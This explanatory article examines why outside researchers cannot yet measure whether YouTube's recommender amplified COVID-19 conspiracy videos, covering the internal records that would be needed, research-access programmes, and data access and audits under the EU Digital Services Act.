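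A rise in the number of videos YouTube removes can mean more misinformation, better detection, a stricter rule or more mistaken removals. Researchers who saved links beforehand, as those at the Oxford Internet Institute did, can confirm that particular videos are gone, but YouTube hasn't published a list of removed videos that would let anyone check the total.

### The records that would answer the question

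With YouTube's internal records, researchers could answer most of the questions the audits leave open. The most basic record is the impression, which shows that YouTube suggested a video to someone. Clicks show how often people chose the suggested video, and the source of each view shows whether the viewer came from the up-next list, the home page, a search, a subscription or another site.

For example, a 5G video might have 100,000 views, of which 20,000 came from searches, 30,000 from Facebook and 50,000 from recommendations, which had two million impressions. Recommendations would account for half the views, and one impression in 40 would have led to a click. With the same figures for every coronavirus video in a given week, a researcher could calculate the two shares in the amplification ratio, *r* and several versions of *b*, for real viewers.

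A fourth record is the score that YouTube's software gave each video for how likely it was to be borderline. Scores from early 2020 would show whether the software rated videos promoting the 5G theory as likely borderline before YouTube banned it. They would also let researchers test the 70% figure on videos they had labelled themselves. Outsiders can apply YouTube's public guidelines for evaluators to a saved list of recommendations, but they can't compare their ratings with the software's scores.

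None of these four records shows what viewers would have watched otherwise. YouTube could test this by turning a demotion off for a random group of users and leaving it on for everyone else. Suppose that, per million users, the group without the demotion watched 900 hours of 5G videos a week from all sources, and the other group watched 500. The demotion would have prevented 400 hours of viewing, after subtracting any that people made up by searching. That difference would also be a rough minimum for how much viewing an unrestricted recommender adds, since the demotion reduces recommendations without ending them.

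YouTube has published a result of this kind, but for demoting tabloid-style videos. Total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving them unrestricted. YouTube reported this effect on its business, but not how the change affected the number of people who saw the tabloid videos.

Some of these records are available outside the company. Channel owners can see how viewers found their videos, and YouTube allows them to give researchers access to their accounts, according to *How it works*, a guide to its research programme. A study of volunteers could use this access, but people who promoted the microchip story have little reason to volunteer, and a channel that YouTube closed in 2020 may have nothing left to share.

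### What researchers can get in late 2026

In December 2019 YouTube said it was exploring ways for outside researchers to study its systems. The programme it later opened gives students, research staff and faculty at accredited universities in about 60 countries expanded access to its data service for research on any topic. They get public information about videos, such as titles, dates and view counts. The programme's guide mentions no impressions, traffic sources or borderline scores. YouTube has also withdrawn the related-videos API that most pandemic crawls used. A second programme, described in Google's *Researcher Engagement*, covers YouTube and other Google services. It admits people from non-profit bodies, but only if they work in the European Union and study the services' effects there.

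The legal route to YouTube's data is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The article applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and YouTube has 416.6 million. Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. For internal data, under Article 40(4), a national regulator must vet them first. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has the final decision on YouTube because Google's European company is in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, publish their results free of charge, and show that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU.

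The European Commission adopted detailed rules for researchers' access to platforms' internal data in July 2025 (European Commission (2025)), and the application portal opened on 28 October. One team applied that day for data from TikTok. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February, finding that it failed five of the seven requirements. Two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the rejection.

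The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a 16 September conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, records that regulators had approved none. Platforms must also publish catalogues of the data they hold so that applicants know what to request, but Weller found these superficial, leaving applicants to guess which internal records exist. Researchers had asked for historical data and the results of platforms' internal experiments, which are the records needed to determine whether YouTube's algorithm promoted COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

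### Risk assessments, audits and the Commission

Large platforms must also assess each year how their services, including their recommender systems, contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content, and pay outside auditors to check their compliance. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the reports don't establish whether companies keep users safe. Some of this year's reports had not yet appeared on 1 December. Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after the company again refused to check users' ages across its site.

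An audit of this kind checks whether YouTube has met its legal duties. Even a favourable one would not let an outsider calculate how often the site recommended conspiracy videos. The Commission brought YouTube under these rules in April 2023, after the main pandemic years.

On 24 July 2026, the European Commission's list of enforcement actions showed five requests for information to YouTube and no formal proceedings against it. In the fourth request, in October 2024, the Commission asked how YouTube had designed its recommender and how it works, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels questions YouTube, Snapchat, TikTok on harmful content measures* (2024).

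TikTok received the same request, and on 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that it had failed to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that the case concerns repeated videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image, and argues that it has implications for other platforms with similar feeds. If the finding stands, YouTube may have to document how its own recommendations respond to a viewer's history. That evidence would still be about the present site, and the harm in TikTok's case doesn't depend on whether the videos are true.

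### Records from 2020 to 2022

Researchers currently have no way to get YouTube's internal records from the pandemic. The two research programmes supply public information about videos that are still online, which leaves out the ones YouTube deleted. Article 40(4) might give access to older records, but an applicant would have to persuade the regulator that data on recommendations from 2020 are necessary for understanding a risk in the EU. The applicant could argue that another pandemic could produce another wave of conspiracy theories. The case would be harder to make for data on American viewers, the group YouTube's 70% figure covers. It is also unclear how much data YouTube has kept. Records of which suggestions it showed to whom take up far more space than a count of views, and they are personal data, which companies have legal reasons to delete.

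Today's recommender is a poor substitute for the one YouTube ran in 2020. YouTube adjusts the system often, and Tomlein and colleagues got very different results for vaccines when they repeated a 2019 experiment two years later. YouTube has also deleted many of the original videos and dropped most of its COVID-19 rules, and few people now come to the 5G theory without having heard of it. A low share of conspiracy videos in 2026 would not show that the share was low in April 2020, and a high share might result from YouTube having dropped those rules.

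Audits of the current site can still test general mechanisms, such as how quickly the home page adapts to a new interest. To show what happened during the pandemic, YouTube could publish monthly totals of impressions and views by source for the videos it removed under its COVID-19 rules, if it still has the data. Totals for thousands of videos would not identify any viewer, and outsiders could compare them with the recommendation lists researchers saved at the time.
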